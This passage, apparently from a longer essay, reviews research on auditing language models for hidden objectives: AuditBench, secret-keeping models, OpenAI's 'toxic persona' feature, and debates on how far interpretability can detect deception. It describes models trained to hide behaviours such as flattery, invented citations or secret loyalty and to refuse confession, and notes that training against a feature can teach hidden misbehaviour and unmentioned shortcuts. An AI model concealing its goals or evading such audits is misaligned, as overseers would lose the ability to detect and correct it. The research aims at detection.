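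This shows that a team with enough access can uncover a hidden objective, but not that access to the weights made the difference. If access had no effect and one of the four teams was bound to fail, the restricted team would still have a one-in-four chance of being the one that failed. That team also lacked the training data, which included documents describing the reward model's errors, so a team with the data but not the weights might have succeeded.

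In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test with 56 models and an automated investigator. They trained each version of a model with 70 billion weights to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, inventing citations or secret loyalty to a country. Some versions learned their behaviour from sample conversations and others from documents describing it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method.

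The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. Each tool was tested in 896 runs, 16 on each model.

Chat alone succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools used only the model's inputs and outputs. One has the model continue raw text, without the usual conversation format, so that it may reveal things it has learned not to reveal as an assistant. Another has it write the user's next message, and a third supplies the opening words of its reply. When a helper model generated many varied inputs for these tools, success rose to 58.0%, 53.2% and 51.6%. Without the helper, they did no better than chat.

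Tools that examine the model's internals helped less. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and received the milder training against confession, five such tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On those that had learned from conversations, success stayed at about 34%. Steering the model towards honesty lowered overall success to 22.3%. Models with the stronger training against confession were harder still, and some tools that had helped with other models lowered success on these.

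The result depends on the investigator as well as the tools. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced relevant evidence that the agent then failed to use. The agent might neglect the tool, miss the evidence among irrelevant output, or notice a clue without drawing the right conclusion. A more capable investigator might therefore learn more from the same view of the network's internals, but it might also ask better questions without that view.

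Another experiment suggests that even a better investigator could not always find a model's hidden knowledge by reading its activations alone. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) used models that keep a secret. Researchers could extract secrets from the models' internal states even when the models never stated them. But when an investigator asked about the secret directly, supplying the opening words of the model's answer worked better than reading the activations. A model can refuse such a question without using the secret, in which case its activations may not contain it. Activations show only what the network is processing at the time, so an investigator still has to find an input that makes the model use the secret.

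### The feature behind the hostile answers

The best evidence that examining a model's internals can help with a real fault comes from OpenAI's work on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrow bad examples makes it hostile in general. In June 2025, OpenAI researchers compared how active a sparse autoencoder's features were before and after such training. One feature that had become more active, which they called a "toxic persona" feature, also responded strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text.

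When the researchers increased the feature's activity in an undamaged model, the model gave hostile answers. Decreasing it in a damaged model reduced such answers. In some cases the feature's activity rose while the model still passed the ordinary tests, so it could serve as an early warning.

This suggests that training on insecure code makes the model hostile in other contexts because the model already had a pattern for imitating bad characters, and the training examples strengthened it. Someone with this explanation can predict that training on other kinds of bad advice will have a similar effect, and can monitor the feature when testing new training data.

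The feature was more useful for noticing the problem than for repairing it, since a developer could have tried retraining on good examples without knowing about the feature. The feature was also easier to find because the researchers already knew about the hostile answers and had a sound model for comparison. Someone investigating an unknown fault may have neither that knowledge nor such a model.

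### How much is there to understand?

Two essays from the spring of 2025 drew different lessons from work like this. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for something like a brain scan for AI, and hoped that by 2027 interpretability would reliably detect most problems in a model. He feared that very powerful systems would arrive before then, and thought it unacceptable for people to understand so little about how such systems work. He cited the experiment with the hidden objective as a sign that the tools were becoming useful.

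Neel Nanda, who had taken apart the network that adds and now led an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argued that interpretability will not reliably find deception by itself. Its tools make errors and miss parts of the network, and failing to find a deceptive mechanism doesn't show that there is none. Nanda thought that tests that don't look inside the model have serious weaknesses too, and recommended using both, so that one may catch what the other misses. AuditBench's results fit this view better than Amodei's hopes, although the field is young and AuditBench tested only the tools available at the time.

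Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"* raises the more radical possibility that neural networks have no full explanation. It compares them to markets and evolution, which produce order without a designer, and draws on the physicist Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility. A process is irreducible if even someone who knows all its rules has to carry out every step to find the result. Wolfram suspects that training finds such processes because they work, and that forcing networks to be understandable would make them less capable. The essay also quotes Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, who worries that a large share of a network's features may be too rare for current methods to find.

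Irreducibility would rule out a short account of everything a network does, but not reliable answers to particular questions. Claude proved that programs from 123 libraries don't crash, even though nobody had a shortcut to their output. The network that adds had a short explanation, although nobody designed it to have one. Olah's worry is more serious for control, because a dangerous behaviour may well be rare.

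Hyperdimensional argues something close to the case for predictive control. It concludes that rules demanding perfect explanations will age badly, but it expects engineers to make these systems fairly predictable, perhaps very predictable.

### What would count as understanding a model?

People who disagree about whether anyone can understand a language model often have different standards in mind. The most demanding standard is being able to build the model by hand. Krueger (2022), in *Cars and Elephants*, used this standard to question whether researchers should try to understand trained networks at all. If they can understand a network that thoroughly, they may do better to build an understandable system from the start, just as it is easier to repair a car than to turn an elephant into a safe vehicle.

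In the discussion that followed, Nanda doubted that anyone would understand a powerful system well enough to build it from scratch. He proposed a lower standard, which was that researchers could trace any behaviour to a few pieces of the network and follow how those pieces produce it. He thought researchers probably couldn't meet even this standard, but that meeting it would be a huge success.

Ryan Greenblatt, who worked on the internals of models at Redwood Research, argued that people can get some evidence about whether a model is lying without knowing how it chooses between "is" and "was". Krueger replied that they probably do need to know such things to determine whether it is lying. Both can be right, because evidence requires less understanding than a guarantee does. Scott Emmons asked how anyone offering a guarantee could rule out that the part of the model they don't understand would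 break it.

Koen Holtman compared a neural network to a program that an amateur has adjusted until it passes every test. He said software engineers had long ago given up on proving such programs safe after they were written. Claude's proofs about existing libraries have weakened this objection to proving a finished system safe. But nobody has defined "never deceives" as exactly as "never crashes", so there is no equally exact statement about deception to prove about a network.

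The experiments suggest a more practical standard, applying Woodward's test to one behaviour at a time and including side effects and changes that nobody has tried yet. The label on the "primary" feature fails this test. The toxic persona feature passes part of it, since the researchers could both increase and reduce the behaviour. Wang and Veitch's random heads show that a successful change isn't enough, because changes elsewhere might work equally well, and researchers have to check for that too. Nanda and colleagues made a similar check on the adding network.

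By this standard, partial understanding should help more with finding faults than with producing behaviour. A developer who wants a certain behaviour can score attempts at it and use training or a prompt search to improve the score. They can't do this for a fault nobody has thought of, so even a vague reason to suspect one is useful, because an investigator can then test for it using the model's inputs and outputs. Someone who changes the network by hand needs to understand much more, since the change may affect behaviour they weren't thinking about.

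In AxBench, the simplest internal method was the best at recognising concepts but poor at producing them. However, the researchers had named those concepts beforehand and supplied examples. In AuditBench, where the investigator had to discover the model's faults, clever questioning worked better than examining its internals.

Developers might also want to use a fault-finding signal as a training target. Krueger lists training against signs of deception among the common reasons for doing interpretability. But training against an internal feature could teach a network to misbehave without activating that feature, much as Google's accidental penalty led a model to take more shortcuts without mentioning them. Developers who want to keep using a feature to find faults therefore have good reason to leave it out of the reward.
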